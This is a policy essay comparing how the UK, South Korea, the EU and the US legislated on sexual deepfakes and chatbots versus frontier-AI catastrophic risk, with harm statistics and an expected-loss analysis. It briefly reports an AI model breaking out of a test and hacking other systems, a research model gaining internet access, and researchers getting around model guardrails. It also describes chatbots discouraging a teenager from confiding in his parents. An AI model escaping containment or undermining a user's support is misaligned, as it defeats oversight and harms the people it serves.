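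## Do other democracies show the same pattern?

Some explanations for the American gap, such as the December 2025 executive order, don't apply abroad. If other democracies also acted on sexual deepfakes first and on frontier models later or never, the cause is probably more general, and salience is one candidate. The United Kingdom and South Korea acted in that order, but the European Union fits the pattern less clearly.

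| | First law on sexual deepfakes | First binding duty on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Passed October 2023, in force January 2024 | None by early December 2026 |
| South Korea | Passed March 2020, in force June 2020 | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 |
| European Union | Adopted May 2024; member states have until June 2027 to comply | Adopted June 2024, applies since August 2025 |

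### The United Kingdom: two promises in one sentence

Britain allows an unusually direct comparison because one party promised both kinds of law in the same sentence. In *Kickstart economic growth*, part of its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won a large majority that July. British ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so their bills usually pass, and no governor can veto them. Almost two and a half years later, Labour has kept its promise on deepfakes but not the one on AI companies.

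The previous Conservative government had already made sharing a sexual deepfake a crime by replacing the old "revenge porn" offense with one that covers any image that "shows or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*. Labour then made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake or ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed that offense in June 2025, according to the law firm Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, but it took effect only on February 6, 2026. By then a scandal had broken over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which produced 3 million sexualized images, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026). Lawtons believes the spread of explicit deepfakes forced the government to speed up. The scandal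 probably affected when the offense took effect, but it can't explain why Parliament had created it months earlier.

A ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, followed soon afterward. Baroness Bertin, a member of the unelected House of Lords, proposed an amendment, and ministers responded with their own clause, according to Hanson and Levitt's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The ban became law on April 29, 2026, in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The act makes it a crime to make or supply such a tool, and bans AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse material. It also requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, according to the government. The bans on tools and models go further than most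 American deepfake laws, but only some of the act had come into force by early July, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The frontier bill never appeared. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models (Euronews, 2024). The speech included more than 35 bills but no specific AI law (Reuters, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, 2024). By autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese quotes a lawyer who thinks this is an overstatement, because a developer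 who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but isn't forbidden to train. A ban on training in Britain also wouldn't protect people there from a model trained in California.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed ten gaps (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). For example, officials can't demand access to a model or halt its release, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models before release, but only because the companies agree.

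The nearest thing to a frontier law is a proposed amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill. On October 12, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of near misses. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed a clause to help it find out how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Even on Smith's reading, companies will have no new duties until ministers use that power. The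 bill was still going through Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

On December 6 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his two main reasons, which were that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that no country could pass such a law alone. South Korea has already done so, which counts against the second reason. There is little evidence on whether Britain would lose access. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, and the EU's figure is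 only four percentage points higher. But the EU has been able to fine frontier developers only since August 2026, so the full effect of its law may not have appeared yet.

Constantin also reports that officials have a narrower worry, that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. Because that access depends on voluntary arrangements, ministers have a reason to avoid legislating.

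The way ministers present their record suggests that salience matters. Narayan began a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), with "new social harms" and took credit for the ban on AI-made intimate images. But he also announced plans that day for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain fits the pattern well, but because these ministers have plainly noticed catastrophic risk, it is weaker evidence that a lack of attention causes the pattern.

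### South Korea: a scandal and a quiet compromise

South Korea made it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes in 2020. In August 2024 the public learned that users of Telegram chat rooms, many of them teenagers, were exchanging fake nude images of classmates and teachers. About a month later, on September 26, the National Assembly extended the law to anyone who knowingly possesses or watches a sexual deepfake, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (a little over $20,000).

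Three months later the same legislature passed the AI Basic Act, though there had been no comparable scandal over frontier models. Few Koreans were probably thinking about AI law that December, because the president had just declared martial law and been impeached for it. The act merged 19 earlier bills and mostly promotes the AI industry. But Article 32 requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. An implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California's SB 53, which was enacted nine months after the Korean act passed.

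A company that ignores an order to correct a violation of Article 32 faces a fine of up to 30 million won. A person who watches a sexual deepfake faces the same maximum fine and can also go to prison. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that fine would be about 0.004% of revenue. The government promised not to impose fines on companies for at least the first year. South Korea shows that a legislature can regulate frontier models without a vivid disaster, but companies had little reason to fight a duty with such a small penalty.

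### The European Union

The European Union is the main counterexample. Its AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and South Korea.

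These duties began almost two years before the deadline for member states to criminalize sexual deepfakes under an EU directive on violence against women. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how early the EU acted on catastrophic risk relative to deepfakes. Member states make most criminal law, and some acted before the deadline, including France, which passed its own law against sexual deepfakes in May 2024. "Systemic risk" is also broader than catastrophic risk, since it includes serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole.

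One might expect the Commission to have supplied the frontier duties, because voters do not elect its members and it has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. But its original draft, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, in hiring or policing for example. The draft required labels on deepfakes and contained no duties for general-purpose models. Those entered in stages:

1. In December 2022, ministers from the national governments, meeting in the Council, agreed to extend some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to explain a text that had taken months to negotiate.
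2. In June 2023 the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models".
3. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. France and Germany each had a prominent AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.
4. In December, negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.
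5. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

So the unelected body left frontier models out, and elected politicians added them. Even in the EU, deepfakes came first in the drafting.

The procedure gave the drafters some protection from voters, more than being unelected did. The Council and Parliament settled the final text in closed negotiations, which few Europeans follow closely. The bill was also two and a half years old by the time of the deal, so supporters of frontier duties never needed a public campaign to get a bill introduced. Unelected experts mattered most at the end, when they turned a vague phrase into a list of mostly catastrophic dangers.

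### Allowing for the age of each problem

Sexual deepfakes are an older problem than frontier models, so we would expect the laws against them to be older too. They became widely known in December 2017, when the technology site Motherboard reported on a Reddit user who put actresses' faces into pornography. For frontier models, a reasonable starting point is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though someone who thinks legislators should have noticed sooner might choose OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, from May 2020. The table gives the approximate number of months from each starting point until the first law passed.

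| | Deepfakes, from December 2017 | Frontier models, from ChatGPT | Frontier models, from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. states | Under 25 | 34 | 64 |
| South Korea | 27 | 25 | 55 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 48 so far | 78 so far |
| European Union | 77 | 18 | 48 |

If the delay is measured from ChatGPT's release, only the American states were clearly slower to legislate on frontier models than on deepfakes. South Korea took about as long to legislate on each, and Britain has not yet waited as long for a frontier law as it did for its first deepfake law. If the delay is measured from GPT-3's release, only the EU acted faster on frontier models. The order in which the laws passed is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the difference in their strength, as in South Korea's penalties, is better evidence.

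### What separates the cases?

Ministers' control of the parliamentary agenda explains how Britain could have no frontier AI law even though many of its legislators want one. When ministers decline to introduce a bill, backbenchers can do little except amend other bills. But the same control helped ministers ban nudification tools quickly, so it doesn't explain which subjects they choose.

Legislators don't need to be insulated from voters to act on catastrophic risk, since South Korea's elected, single-chamber legislature passed a frontier duty. In Britain, some members of the House of Lords, who never face an election, called in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In a June debate, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating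 on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a peer also pushed for the nudification ban, and the elected members of the Commons committee identified a similar lack of power to stop a dangerous release. On this evidence, being unelected doesn't make legislators care more about catastrophic risk than about visible harm.

The size of the domestic AI industry doesn't predict much either. Britain has no independent frontier developer of its own, so local companies had little to lose from a law, but dependence on foreign developers made ministers cautious. California has more leading AI companies than any of the other places and still acted. Bargaining power may matter more than size, since a developer could give up the British market more easily than California or the whole EU. This doesn't explain South Korea, unless the duties in its law were too weak to make any company consider leaving.

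The EU and South Korea both included frontier duties in a much broader AI law. Legislators who wanted industrial policy or rules on hiring software had to vote for the whole package, so the frontier duties could pass without a separate constituency concerned about catastrophic risk. In the American states, the broad AI bills of 2025 failed, and frontier duties had to pass on their own.

This can only be a hypothesis, because there are just three cases and they differ in at least four ways. The cases also aren't independent, since Korean and American legislators could study the EU's drafts while writing their own. But they do refute the strong claim that a democracy can't put binding duties on frontier developers until after a disaster. Britain may soon become a fourth case. If its cybersecurity clause becomes law and ministers use it to make developers test their models, Britain too will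 have imposed frontier duties through a bill about something else.

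## What happened in 2026 when catastrophic AI risk became news?

Before 2026, American legislators who wanted to act on catastrophic AI risk had few widely reported incidents to cite. Several occurred within months that year, which makes 2026 a partial natural test of the salience explanation. If that explanation is right, the incidents should have led to bills on catastrophic risk. Members of Congress introduced a series of such bills afterward, but none had become law by early December, and the executive branch had acted first. The states provide weaker evidence because most legislatures had ended their regular sessions before the biggest stories broke.

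### From April to December

- **April:** Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterward, especially among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.
- **June 2:** President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models.
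- **June 4:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.
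- **July:** More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.
- **July 23:** In the same week that an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked other systems, House members announced two bipartisan bills. One was the FRONTIER Act. The other would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
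- **September 7–13:** After alarming news from Anthropic, many politicians called for immediate action, as Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, reported.
- **September 20 to October 1:** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- **Early October:** The White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee came out in favor of a kill switch, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
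- **November 3:** Democrats won both houses of Congress.
- **November 30:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.
- **Early December:** Members of Congress put forward the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

### The executive branch acts first

Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The framework was to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

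Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Later, OpenAI limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order said about licensing.

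In December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, whereas Illinois's audits don't start until 2028.

The executive branch could move this quickly because it already had export-control powers that it could use without a vote. It also acted on a weakness in two products before anybody had been hurt, so a government evidently doesn't need a victim to restrict a frontier model. But officials can also withdraw restrictions they impose by letter. The Anthropic models were back after 19 days, and a later president could revoke the order itself, whereas a statute would be much harder to undo.

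### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. It was published in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that openly favors strong legislation. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. No state frontier AI law now in force lets officials block a dangerous model.

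| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Rep. Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before releasing a model | Models must meet government safety standards before release |
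| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Newly announced bill | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Its July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It set heavier duties for "large" and "very large" developers, based on their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have had 180 days to write the required rules. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill established this office only in a single line among the definitions.

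The bill grew out of a draft that was broader than the state laws in a way that matters for early warning. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft would have required companies to report some safety incidents even if nobody was harmed. A company might therefore have had to report a model that escaped and broke into another company's computers, which New York probably doesn't require. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also didn't require all the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. But it left out New York's rule about models that deceive their developers.

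Preemption changed most between June and December. Unlike the June draft, the July bill would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, and left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft again combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would have preempted stronger state laws.

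That change weakened the bill's bipartisan support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised version. Preemption may have been much of what the bill offered Republicans.

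The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this authority would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

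None of the three is close to passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate in January (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). So in Congress, as in the states, it was still easier to advance a bill on a visible harm.

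### What the midterms changed

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton thinks voters punished Republicans over prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, but that anger at the administration's support for the AI industry was also a powerful factor.

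Newton's examples are mostly about data centers. The Democrat who unseated the governor of Texas had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new ones, and the winner of Ohio's Senate race called his opponent "the face of data centers". Voters also approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 jurisdictions. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, adds that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These are all visible harms or familiar worries, so even if campaigning on AI won the Democrats some seats, that is weak evidence that voters wanted licenses for frontier models.

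The election could still produce such a law, because the winners can do more with their majorities than voters asked for. Hashim considers strong legislation much more likely than before, and he predicts that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing, will pass in the first few months of 2027. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans. He also expects legislators to fear the industry's super PACs less after those groups' poor results.

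That forecast is bold because Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes two thirds of each house. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out this obstacle. Even with the largest Democratic majorities Hashim estimates, an override would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, since the midterm defeat gives him a reason to doubt the advisers who steered him toward the industry.

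WilmerHale makes the safer prediction that congressional oversight and enforcement activity will increase in the coming year. That seems sound, even though a law firm has a commercial reason to tell clients that scrutiny is coming, because the new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Newton warns that the hearings may not lead to a law. After the 2016 election, Congress debated social media for years and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving most of the regulating to judges and juries.

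### Did attention produce the bills?

Two of the 2026 bills fit the salience explanation closely. Representative Ted Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill within days of the OpenAI incident, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes this bill as a direct response to the employees' statement in July, so a warning from experts was apparently enough to prompt a bill without a victim or an accident.

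The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern less well, because its central provisions were already in the June draft, seven weeks before the OpenAI incident. One co-sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, linked the bill to that week's breakout in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. The incident seems to have made an existing proposal more urgent, as Love Canal did for Superfund. The earlier Mythos announcement may have mattered more. According to Bullock, Trahan has said that it motivated her.

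It is difficult to say how much of the legislative response was due to salience, because the incidents were informative as well as noticeable. Before April, a legislator could reasonably doubt that an AI model would soon be dangerous in a cyberattack. If she changed her mind after Mythos, she may simply have been responding to new evidence. A count of bills can't show whether legislators reacted more strongly than that evidence justified.

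Several other things changed in the same months. AI companies had begun to ask for rules, and Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation". The White House, which had been trying to block state laws, was now restricting models itself. States had passed three frontier laws, so supporters of a federal bill could offer companies one set of rules in place of fifty. It was also an election year. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that by early June Democrats were already introducing many AI bills, under pressure from voters worried about AI's effects on their communities. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act came a month after the Democrats' victory, so the election may explain the bills' strength as well as the incidents do.

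Lawmaking on visible harms didn't slow down. California's SB 1119, on chatbots and children, became law on September 10, the same week as the alarming news from Anthropic. New York's chatbot law followed in late October. Some legislators worked on both kinds of harm. In June, Schiff and a Republican colleague, John Curtis, introduced a bill to protect children from chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Less than six months later, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act.

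The lack of a federal frontier law by December is weak evidence against the salience explanation, because even popular bills take time. The TAKE IT DOWN Act met almost no opposition and still became law about nineteen months after the incident in Texas. A frontier law that took as long would be enacted in November 2027, counting from the Mythos announcement, or in February 2028, counting from the OpenAI incident.

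## Is it a mistake to put visible harms first?

Legislatures kept passing deepfake and chatbot laws in 2026 while the federal frontier bills remained pending. Whether that order is a mistake depends partly on how much harm deepfakes and chatbots do, and at least one widely reported number on the subject was badly wrong.

### Sexual deepfakes

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC (2025) announced that reports related to generative AI had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The total for 2025 was 1.5 million, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

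A report is a notice of a suspected incident, so the number of reports is not the number of victims or AI-made images. About 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, explained that these reports flagged apparent matches with known images of real victims, not AI-generated images. When people at Amazon reviewed the matches, they found that 99.6% were false positives. The company confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

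NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports that did not come from Amazon:

| What the report involved | Reports |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools to alter abuse material, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |
| Trying to make abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in AI training data | 12,000 |
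| Making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, which leaves some 70,000 of the 1.5 million unexplained. About 182,000 reports, roughly an eighth of the 1.5 million, involved someone making, trying to make or possessing AI-generated abuse material. Most of those people were probably outside the United States, as in CyberTipline reports generally. Still, NCMEC received only 67,000 AI-related reports in all of 2024, so the number rose about fivefold even excluding Amazon's reports. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

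Surveys are a better guide to how many people are victims. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, reports that 6% of American teenagers said they had been victims of a deepfake nude. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports 4%. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports household surveys in 11 countries. In some of them, up to 4% of children said it had happened to them in the past year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent.

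*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a far higher number, with 36% of 557 American teenagers saying someone had made such an image of them without permission. More than half said they had made one themselves with a "nudification" tool. That is hard to believe, because it is nearly four times the 15% who had created ordinary sexual images in an earlier meta-analysis that Steel cites. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their children take part, and those families may be unusual.

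Prevalence research is scant and often lumps deepfakes together with other image abuse, according to the review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*. But if 4% is about right, and there are roughly 20 million Americans aged 13 to 17, about 800,000 of them have been victims. That estimate is much lower than the famous statistic suggested, but much higher than the roughly 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material that NCMEC has identified since 2023.

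The tools can also produce images fast. The New York Times (2026) estimated that the chatbot Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Many showed women in bikinis rather than nude, so this estimate isn't comparable with the survey figures.

### Chatbots and minors

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 in which 90% had used a chatbot. Those who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. The researchers could not tell whether chatbots had worsened these students' mental health or whether students already in distress were more likely to use them. A psychologist who was not involved in the survey thinks both may be happening.

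Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. A California judge is now handling 33 coordinated cases against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

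The number of lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death. In Thorn's 2026 survey, 67% of minors had used a chatbot, so many teenagers who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect. The content of particular conversations, such as a chatbot discouraging a boy from talking to his parents, is better evidence than chatbot use alone.

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no research that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots affected their suicide risk. In most studies, researchers write a single message and send it to a chatbot. Chatbots respond fairly well when the danger is explicit, but worse when a user hints at it over several messages, as teenagers often do. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that regulation is moving faster than the evidence. Critics usually make this complaint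 about laws on catastrophic risk, but here it applies to a harm with known victims.

### Election deepfakes

The gap between feared and actual harm was widest in elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters.

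For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that something similar could be made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Crude edits, such as slowing a speech down to make the speaker sound drunk, appeared seven times as often as AI content in one collection of misinformation about the American election. Kapoor and Narayanan think that the hard part is reaching people who are willing to believe a lie, and that AI does little to help with that.

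Their review relies on a database that includes only cases somebody noticed, so a deepfake that fooled everyone would be missing. They also didn't measure persuasion. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up partisan hostility, an effect that a count of deceptive videos would miss. And the review can't show what the much better tools of 2026 might do.

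A later study, *Generative Propaganda* (2025), also found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent. They do this partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Laws against election deepfakes may therefore partly explain the lack of deception, even though courts have struck down two of California's.

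On this evidence, the case for putting visible harms first is weakest for election deepfakes, and if legislators spent too much time on any visible harm, it was probably that one.

False alarms may also make people complacent about later warnings. In The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein points out that the availability heuristic can lead people who easily recall exaggerated warnings to decide there is nothing to fear. A legislator who remembers the predicted flood of election deepfakes might discount a warning about AI-designed pathogens, although the two risks are largely unrelated.

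### The argument that the order is wrong

The usual argument for putting catastrophic risk first is based on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but limited one, whether or not anyone can picture it.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for acting before a catastrophe. A legislature that writes a bad deepfake law can see the results and amend it. Nobody could learn from human extinction, which is Wiener's reason for acting beforehand. But this reasoning applies only to the worst outcomes. Under SB 53, an attack that injured 60 people would count as a catastrophe, and society would survive it and learn from it.

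An example with invented numbers shows how far expected loss can settle the matter. Suppose that sexual deepfakes do $1 billion of harm a year in the United States, and that an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion. The expected losses are equal if the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year:

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Above that probability, catastrophic risk is the bigger problem. But a legislature can't vote to remove a problem. It can only pass a law that reduces the problem by some amount, so it should compare what the two laws would achieve:

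benefit of the deepfake law = $1 billion × share of the harm it prevents

benefit of the frontier law = probability × $1 trillion × share of the risk it removes

Setting these equal gives the probability at which priorities reverse:

reversal probability = 0.1% × (share of deepfake harm prevented ÷ share of catastrophic risk removed)

| Deepfake harm prevented | Catastrophic risk removed | Yearly probability at which priorities reverse |
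|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |

The answer varies by a factor of a thousand, although the size of each harm is the same in every row. Two people who agree completely about the danger from AI could still disagree about which bill to pass if only one of them thinks published safety frameworks change what companies do.

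The table also suggests why putting visible harms first might be right initially but wrong later. A state's first deepfake law might prevent 10% of the harm and its fifth only 1%, which would lower the reversal probability tenfold. The relevant comparison is between the next deepfake law and the next frontier law, and most states already have a deepfake law but no frontier law.

If the catastrophe is extinction, valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each makes the loss 80,000 times as large as the one in the example. The reversal probability in the second row then falls from 1% a year to about one in 8 million a year. Almost anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction at all would have to put the frontier law first.

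That conclusion is too quick, because the same arithmetic would favor a law against any imaginable extinction scenario, however far-fetched. The calculation also depends on the law reducing the risk. If a frontier law pushed development toward less careful companies and raised the risk even slightly, the same calculation would make its expected harm enormous. When the stakes are that high, whether a law raises or lowers the risk matters more than the exact probability of the disaster, and nobody has measured that effect for any frontier law.

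Finally, a legislature can pass both laws, as California did in 2025. If the two don't compete for time or votes, legislators don't need to rank them, and each should pass if its benefit exceeds its cost. A frontier law that cost $50 million a year and removed 1% of the risk in the original example would be worth passing if the yearly probability of catastrophe were above 0.5%.

### The case for putting visible harms first

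Expected loss leaves out what a government owes to people who are already being hurt. A girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude picture of her has a claim on the state now, and she shouldn't have to wait while analysts estimate hypothetical losses. UNICEF makes this argument about deepfakes, saying that children "cannot wait for the law to catch up". On this view, a legislature that let the abuse continue because a different bill had a higher expected value would wrong her, even if its estimates were correct.

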